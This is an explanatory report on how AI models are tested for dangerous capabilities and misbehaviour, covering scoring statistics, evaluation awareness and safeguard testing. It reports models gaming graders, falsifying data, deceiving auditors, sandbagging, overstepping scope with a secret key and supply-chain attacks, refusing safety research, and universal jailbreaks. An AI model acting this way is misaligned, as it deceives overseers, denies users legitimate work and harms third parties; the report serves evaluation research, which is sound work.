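Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would rank models. His estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so a combined score might be almost useless or very good. He argues that nobody should base a release decision on such a number. He worked alone and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. He asks an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. His tests don't cover weapons or loss of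 control, where format might matter more or less.

Neither format is correct for every purpose. A hiring tool that must choose between two candidates does something much like answering a multiple-choice question, but a chatbot giving career advice doesn't. In *Best Practice*, the network advises evaluators to make prompts, tasks and interactions resemble real use as closely as they can. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the network's discussions in 2025, reports that members agree evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but have not yet agreed on how to do it.

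### Getting the same result twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Testers can turn this randomness off, but answers still vary somewhat because of how the company running the model processes requests. Different companies may also run the same model with less memory for long conversations or with its internal numbers rounded off to save money. A tester who unknowingly used one of these weakened versions might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless. The network therefore tells testers to record the model's version, the provider and every setting, and to compare early results with published ones before starting the full test.

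Running each task several times can show how consistent a model is, which an average score does not. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers ran each task five times on 14 models. The same model often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next, under identical conditions. Two models can therefore have the same average but differ in consistency. If one model always solves seven of ten tasks and never solves the other three, while another solves each task 70% of the time, both average 70%.

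The Princeton researchers are mainly interested in reliability, and by that standard the first model is better because its owner can find out which three tasks to avoid giving it. The difference also matters for misuse. An attacker who can try five times has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one success from the second model on any given task, but would still fail at three of the ten tasks with the first model. Running each task only once could not distinguish the two models.

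A reproducible result can still be wrong. If ten teams all use the same poor prompt, they may all get the same low score.

### How a capable model can look harmless

A model that does badly on a test of dangerous capability may still have the capability, because elicitation can fail in several ordinary ways.

A prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The network advises using the same marking criteria for every model, but adapting the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A model that can write a correct program may also fail if the testers give it no way to run the program and fix mistakes. Short limits on time or computing, such as AISI's token limit on its cyber tasks, can stop a model halfway through a task that it would have finished.

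Refusals are particularly misleading because they make a safeguard look like ignorance. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the chemistry questions but refuses half of all the questions at random. If the scoring program marks every refusal as wrong, the model scores 40%. A criminal who got past the refusals would have the help of a model that could answer 80%. Searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a model can refuse by being vague. In Gringras' study, using keywords to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a version of the model without refusal training. A model might also underperform on purpose, which requires separate tests.

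The number of attempts can change the score as much as the prompt does. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 72% in 12 and 99.5% in 50. A Future of Life Institute comparison of developers' reports on models from 2025 lists five attempts for some of Anthropic's virology tests, 12 for some of OpenAI's cyber tests, and 10 to 50 for Google DeepMind's cyber tests. A reader can't compare such scores without knowing how many attempts each model had.

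Which score to use depends partly on whether an attacker could recognise a success. A hacker who gets into a computer knows that the attempt worked, so counting the best of 50 attempts is reasonable. A novice with 50 different answers to a chemistry question may not know which one is right, so the model's success rate on a single attempt may be a better guide.

Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep changing the prompt until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the prompt may contain hints that help only with those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside a few questions to experiment with, using 70–80% of the total to improve the prompts, and saving 20–30% for the final score. With only 100 questions, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final score. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb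 and the absolute number of questions matters more.

Testers can't prove that no better prompt exists, but a developer can give useful evidence by reporting how the score changed with each round of elicitation. If it rose from 20% to 35% to 50% over three rounds and the testers then ran out of time, the model can probably do better than 50%. If ten more rounds made no difference, 50% is a more convincing estimate of what the model can do.

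The EU Code requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", but a developer could try two prompts and report that it had done elicitation. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The entries for the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) read "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done more than they reported, but outsiders have no reason to treat a low score from them as the limit of what their models can do.

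### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer usefully separates them. AISI's longest cyber tasks had reached this point by May 2026.

Once a model saturates a test of dangerous capability, the developer can't use the score as reassurance. A model that gets every virology question right may be slightly better than the experts or far better, and the test can't show which. The developer needs a harder test, or one that measures something closer to the harm.

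A saturated safety test can hide large differences between models. If one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and another refuses 99.9%, their scores may look almost the same, but the first complies ten times as often. A developer that kept running such a test would get an excellent score for every new model and learn very little from it.

Mistakes in the answer key also become important near the top of the scale. If three answers out of 100 in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that scores 99% has probably seen the key or made the same mistakes as its author. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, made models look overconfident when they had solved the task. Removing the faulty questions improved almost every model's score for predicting its own success.

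### How one scoring rule changed a result more than twentyfold

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that it completes successfully half the time. The model often cheated, for example by obtaining hidden information on some tasks about how the grader would check its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

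| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these rules measures the model's ability well. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting those attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes mixes skill at software with skill at exploiting the test. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The usual rule also depends on METR detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat would count as a success.

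METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "critical" level for self-improvement. It based this conclusion mainly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A summary that gave only "11.3 hours" would mislead readers about how precise the measurement was and why METR was reassured.

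A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary by chance if METR repeated the same procedure, but it doesn't account for the possibility that METR should have used a different one. The interval for the usual rule stops at 40 hours, yet changing the rule gives estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For a large set of independent questions, the calculation is short. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error, which measures the typical chance variation in the score, is:

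√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The best model on DualChem got about 67% of 600 questions right. The standard error of that score is √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side, from 63% to 71%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it would take 2,400 questions.

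This formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that further runs couldn't fail. An exact interval avoids this by including every true success rate reasonably compatible with the result.

Exact intervals matter for AISI's cyber ranges because each model gets only about ten runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs of The Last Ones, which gives an interval from about 7% to 65%. The newer version succeeded in six of ten, for an interval of 26% to 88%, which overlaps a great deal with the first. If both versions were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 runs between them, a gap of at least three successes would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these runs alone are weak evidence that it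 is.

Small samples can be enough when the result is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs, which gives an interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate. AISI could therefore be fairly sure that the model usually solves that range, but not that it would usually solve a different one, because all 12 runs used the same network.

The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, but a NIST draft does. NIST published the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 for people who run automated benchmarks. It covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed in March, and the network was still citing the draft in July.

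According to the Princeton researchers, the draft distinguishes two sources of chance variation. One is the randomness in the model's answers, which testers can reduce by repeating each question. The other is the choice of questions, and testers can reduce that variation only by using more questions. A developer that asks 20 questions 100 times each has 2,000 answers, but to only 20 questions. In a companion report, NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical method that also estimates how hard each question is. The method gave correct estimates with less uncertainty than simpler methods.

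### What it means to find no failures

A developer often hopes to find no failures at all, as with the 300 refusals in the opening example. If a model's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, with 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
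|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The 300 refusals are therefore good evidence that the model complies less than 1% of the time, but not that it never complies. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time. If people made a million such requests, it would comply with about 1,000 of them. A developer might accept that many rude replies, but even one reply that gives useful help with a weapon could be too many. It would take about three million trials without a failure to be similarly confident that the rate is below one in a million.

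The rule depends on three assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- **The trials resemble real use.** Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind that the test left out, such as those in which a user reveals distress gradually, and the model fails in half of them. Its real failure rate is at least 0.5%, but the developer would never see these failures, even in three million trials.
- **The trials are independent.** If the 300 requests are ten slight variations on each of 30 ideas, and the variations always get the same result, the developer really has 30 trials. The plausible failure rate is then about 10%.
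- **The grader notices failures.** If an automated grader misses half of them, the plausible rate doubles, from 1% to 2%.

A reported result of "300 tests, no failures" can be accurate even if all three assumptions are false. The number of tests is useful to readers only if they also know where the requests came from, how different they were, and how well the grader did on answers that people had already marked.

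### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Nobody is likely to run three million trials for every hazard, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no result of a trial with a probability. A model that refuses a request once may have a one in ten chance of complying next time, or one in a billion. The two cases look the same in an ordinary test, but the first is much more worrying.

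Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each request in a sample and focused on the ten highest. A larger sample tends to contain a more dangerous worst request, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. They found that this increase followed a regular curve, which they could fit to a few hundred requests and extend to estimate the worst case among many thousands.

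When misuse forecasts used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. A developer would normally prefer overestimates, because an underestimate could lead it to release a dangerous model.

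This approach reduces the number of trials needed, but the trials must still be realistic. Jones and colleagues assumed that test requests came from the same source as those in real use, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model's responses. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the original sample size, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because estimating it for any harmful answer would have required far more computing.

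Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addressed that last problem by estimating the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. Their method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a developer has but an outside evaluator may not.

They also showed how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small, openly available models. When each model answered once, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 answers to each request, between 17.9% and 99.5% had received at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%. A model that looked safer than another after one answer was not always safer after 1,000.

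Some of that rise could come from mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that gives 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. The models were also small and did not reason before answering, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

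Their experiment with rewording is perhaps more worrying for testers. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who used only the original wording could have repeated it thousands of times and still thought the model was safe. Using risk estimates from 30% of the requests, the researchers could predict the worst case among the other 70% fairly well. But both groups came from the same set of rewritten requests, so this doesn't show that the forecast would hold for a new kind of user.

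### Errors across many hazards

A full assessment combines many tests, so a small chance of error in each can become a large chance of error overall. Suppose a model has ten hazards, and the developer has one test for each that misses it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the developer has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of finding all ten hazards and a 65% chance of missing at least one. To bring the chance of a miss below 5%, the developer would need tests that each miss their hazard only about 0.5% of the time.

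False alarms add up in the same way. If each of ten tests wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Managers may then get used to explaining failures away. Retesting can help identify false alarms, but it is biased if the developer repeats only the failed tests. A dangerous model that passes a test 10% of the time has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A fairer rule would set the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

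Real errors are often correlated, because tests can share a flaw. In the extreme case, if one of the ten tests misses its hazard, they all do. The chance of missing at least one hazard then falls from 65% to 10%, but any miss means missing all ten. The average number of missed hazards stays at one per assessment.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared fault makes every test miss its hazard, and that otherwise the tests make independent errors, with each test's overall chance of a miss still 10%. The chance of missing at least one hazard is then about 45%. The chance of missing all ten is slightly more than one in 20, compared with one in ten billion if the errors were fully independent.

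Running the full set of tests on a model already known to have the capabilities being tested can reveal a fault the tests share, as well as a weakness in a single test. Developers can also have a second team build its own prompts, tools and grading for some of the hazards. If both teams run the same code on the same copy of the model, their agreement shows only that the result is reproducible.

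## Testing how a model behaves when it may know it is being tested

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, such as take over a mock network, as long as it didn't cheat. A propensity is harder to establish because it depends on the situation. An animal shelter can judge a dog's strength from one pull on the lead, but a dog that stays calm when staff take away its bowl may still snap at a toddler who does the same.

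Good behaviour in a test may be specific to the test. If staff test a dog by reaching for its food bowl with a plastic hand on a stick, a dog that has learned to ignore plastic hands will pass, even if it would bite a real one. Leading models often write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, so a developer has to work out whether a model that behaved well would also have done so elsewhere.

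### Three ways to measure a tendency

In a scenario test, evaluators give the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sent auditors false measurements to hide a breach of regulations, or used tools it had promised never to use. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals that Apollo wrote into the instructions significantly affected the model's behavior, so the rate of deception in such a test depends partly on the instructions.

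Apollo later found a similar effect in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 runs expected at the earlier rate.

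Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly automate the work. In an automated audit, one model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user and any tool replies. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refuses or shows signs of detecting the test. Another model then grades the transcripts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues studied whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research.

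Audits can cover hundreds of situations cheaply, but the simulated world may contain mistakes that reveal it is a simulation. Rewinding a conversation to try again also makes the results harder to interpret. If an auditor finds one failure after 20 attempts at the same conversation, the failure is real, but a reader who sees only the final transcript would think it much more common than it is.

Developers can instead review or replay real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, cut each conversation off partway, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and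 Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

The monitor gave Astra 34 level 3 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 comparisons. However, OpenAI based these judgements on the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra's reasoning tends to contain less incriminating information than Sol's, which may explain some of the difference. In separate tests, though, monitors that saw only the models' actions worked better on Astra than on Sol.

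### Noticing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Testers need different methods to measure recognition, mentions of the test and changes in behaviour, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently.

Testers usually measure how often a model mentions being tested, because mentions are the easiest sign to count. They use another model to search for such remarks in the "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of these remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A year later, Apollo found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The figure was 50.6% when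 Astra reasoned for as long as its settings allowed. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 is fairer than one between the 2025 and 2026 figures, which come from different models and tests and so don't form a single trend.

Newer models have continued the trend toward greater evaluation awareness. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

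To find awareness that a model doesn't mention, researchers examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They look for a pattern that appears when the model is handling something that resembles a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the share of test transcripts with such a pattern at about 29%. It also breaks the results down by individual turns in the conversations:

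| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Mention of a test only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

A tester who only read what the model wrote would have found awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the internal method found it in 6.8%. But the internal method found no clear sign of it in nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test. Each method misses much of what the other finds, and both may miss other cases.

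Changes in behaviour are the hardest to measure. OpenAI counts "verbalized metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, separately from "oversight gaming", where the model also seems to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. To identify oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought and judge whether the reasoning led to the behaviour, but it acknowledges that this can't establish cause and effect. Astra did more of both than Sol on some tests and less on others.

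A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well because it predicts it will be graded, or carelessly because it treats everything in the test as fake. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour.

Test results may understate how often a model misbehaves if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, but never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, it misbehaves in 1% ÷ (1 − *a*) of the rest.

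| Runs the model recognises as tests | Misbehaviour in the other runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

If Astra's stated awareness of about 50% were all the awareness it had, the true rate would be at most double the measured one. Unstated awareness could make the difference far larger. Awareness also weakens the evidence from runs without misbehaviour. If a model recognises 270 of 300 such runs as tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so a failure rate of 10% in that situation is still plausible. The rate could be even higher, because the runs it didn't recognise may have been the ones that gave it little reason to misbehave.

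Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could see its reasoning for two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned (reliably followed its developers' intentions), because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short. A developer could still complete this item in its assessment by reporting only "misbehaviour in 0.17% of runs", without that caveat. A more useful report would give the rate of test awareness next to the result and show whether the model behaved differently in the runs where it mentioned a test.

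### Deliberate underperformance

Awareness of being tested can also make capability tests unreliable, because a model might do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Testers can't distinguish sandbagging from a failure caused by a poor prompt or a missing tool by looking at the score alone.

Testers can look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving a model a reason to fail. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5 underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, because it needed them to achieve a long-term goal. The tester can run the same questions with and without such an incentive. If a model scores 80% normally and 55% when it has been led to expect that a high score will have bad consequences for it, it is probably underperforming. But this method only detects sandbagging that responds to the planted incentive. A model that held back in both versions would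 score 55% each time, so the comparison would show no gap.

In another kind of test, evaluators instruct the model to underperform and check whether anyone can detect it. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't mean that it underperforms on its own. But if the monitors flag nothing in an ordinary test, that is only weak evidence that the model tried its best.

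This uncertainty affects how people interpret small changes in a score. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests. thezvi worried that awareness of being tested and sandbagging might have contributed, though he admitted that he worries about sandbagging generally. Chance variation or a side effect of training could also explain a small drop.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging isn't conclusive. When UK AISI studied cheating in its cyber evaluations, every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either. If a sandbagging model behaved the same way, neither its answers nor its chain of thought might reveal the problem.

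### Two tests that rank the same models in opposite order

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published results from a new test of whether models stay within the limits of a task. The test put each model in a simulation of a difficult cybersecurity exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model could keep working on the exercise or go after targets outside it.

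Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* notes that it had fewer runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra also deceived the simulated developers who maintained the software. The attacks could not reach real systems because other models wrote all the replies from the simulated internet. AISI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

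OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment. The models had no permission to attack this target. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, which gives 48% for Sol, presents the result as evidence that Astra stays within its intended scope.

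| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: attack on simulated outside software | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: attack on a planted target | 0% | 55.4% |
| Apollo: falsified data labels | 0.17% | 36% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in replayed work | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Astra behaved better than Sol on the last three tests but worse on the first, so a developer that ran only some of them could fairly report either model as the better behaved. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning a general rule about permission. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to resemble its planted-target test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. It also warns that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test covers only two planted services.

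Much of Astra's out-of-bounds behaviour in AISI's test seems to have depended on ambiguous instructions. In earlier figures that OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Both rates are lower than the later 29.2%, and the published summaries don't explain the difference. Two failures in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. In the later tests, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had told it that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

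Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is of little use if the model goes ahead without a real answer, though a developer could still count the request as good behaviour.

AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the results. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. But a model can also mistake a real target for a fake one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers stated that parts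 of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber testing, and UK AISI says one agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

### Whether these tests can still be trusted

Researchers disagree about how much such tests can still show. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal beyond the task itself.

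Selsam and Mallen could both be right, because Selsam is describing a situation that testers can't reliably create, while Mallen is ruling out one explanation for the misbehaviour testers have seen. Mallen also says it is very difficult to make sure that results hold outside the specific settings of a test.

The misbehaviour in these tests mostly fits his account. Models have cheated to get a better score, attacked outside software while trying to solve an exercise, and taken a secret key to investigate a fault. A model hiding a long-term plan would have good reason not to attack anything in front of its testers, particularly if it suspected a test. The results of OpenAI's replay also fit his account. Level 4 on its scale means that an action was part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it in 54,218 tasks. By the rule of three, the rate is plausibly below about one in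 18,000 such tasks, provided the monitor would have recognised a plan.

The disagreement centres on that proviso. Making a complicated plan usually takes a lot of reasoning, and OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought should have some chance of seeing a plan. But models are getting better at working without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If that continues, a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious will be less reassuring, even if no model ever schemes.

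thezvi makes a related argument about trends. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, although it seemed more aware of them. He thinks similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that developers are losing ground. The earlier calculation supports him if awareness suppresses misbehaviour, because the same measured rate then implies a higher rate in the runs the model didn't recognise. If awareness makes a model careless instead, the argument runs the other way. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a similar tension, in which models may be getting safer while also becoming harder to monitor.

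A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines good results more than bad ones. When Astra attacks simulated software, testers have found a real failure they can investigate, even if Astra acted partly because it believed the world was fake. But if a model behaves perfectly, they may have learned only that it recognised the test. A test that models recognise may not be severe in Deborah Mayo's sense, because a badly behaved model could pass it nearly every time.

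### How well the proposed remedies work

Making tests more realistic is the most obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests it helps. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, compared with 41.1% or more in Apollo's invented scenarios. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Replays are also imperfect, since Sol mentioned a test in 2.8% of the same tasks, while the rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

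OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real conversation from a pair. It chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. To check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer before. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out an effect from awareness that the models didn't mention in their reasoning.

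Making tests realistic also conflicts with the need to test for rare, severe behaviour. Employees' ordinary coding tasks seldom give a model a chance to do anything catastrophic. Adding one makes the task less like ordinary work, and so easier for the model to recognise as a test.

Researchers can read a model's activations for signs that it suspects a test, even if it doesn't say so. They can also try to suppress the pattern associated with awareness and run the test again. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's results from doing this. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while other results hardly changed. Anthropic says the model may therefore be more likely to assist with misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. But Anthropic also says that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises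 suspicious requests. If so, the model would do the same with real criminals, and suppressing the pattern would make it worse at recognising their requests.

Researchers could test this by checking whether the same pattern appears when the model reads misuse attempts from real users. The modest change may also understate how differently the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, because suppression reduced its remarks about tests much more than its unstated awareness. The method requires access to a model's internals, and Apollo couldn't see even the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

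Comparing test results with real use avoids having to build a convincing imitation. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. AISI similarly based its supply-chain test on recent incidents.

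Tests built from past incidents check for failures people have already seen. AISI says finding new kinds of failure is still "an urgent and open technical question". Limited use can reveal some new failures, but mainly the common ones. It also involves real tasks, so monitoring has to catch a new failure before it does damage.

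## Testing safeguards and finished products, and when to test

Once careful testing shows that a model can help someone make a toxic chemical, or can't rule this out, the developer gains little by measuring the ability more precisely. The release decision then depends on whether the safeguards would stop people from getting that help.

A careless safeguard test, like a careless capability test, errs by making the model look safer than it is, because a red-teamer who gives up after 20 minutes will report that the safeguards held.

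### What a safeguard test has to state

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers begin by writing down what their safeguards must achieve. For example, if a company forbids customers from using a model for cyberattacks, the requirement is that its safeguards must prevent such use. The requirement should also specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop and what the company assumes about them.

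The developer then lists its safeguards. Refusal training and filters apply to people who already have access to the model, while identity checks can prevent some people from getting access. Other measures keep these safeguards working over time, for example by finding and fixing new weaknesses. Next, the developer gathers evidence, with outsiders running or reviewing the tests, and plans when to test again. Finally, it writes an argument that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

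AISI turned these steps into a template. A developer could fill it in with a sentence such as "expert red-teaming found no serious weaknesses", but a reader can't interpret that without knowing which attackers the red-teamers imitated, how long they tried, which version they attacked and what they would have counted as serious.

When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports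 that the test counted any prohibited cyber content as a failure. Some of that content may have been of little use to a real attacker.

UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so testing whether anyone can get through is seldom informative. The work required varies much more, and for biological misuse the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Protection can also differ greatly between types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that models' scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

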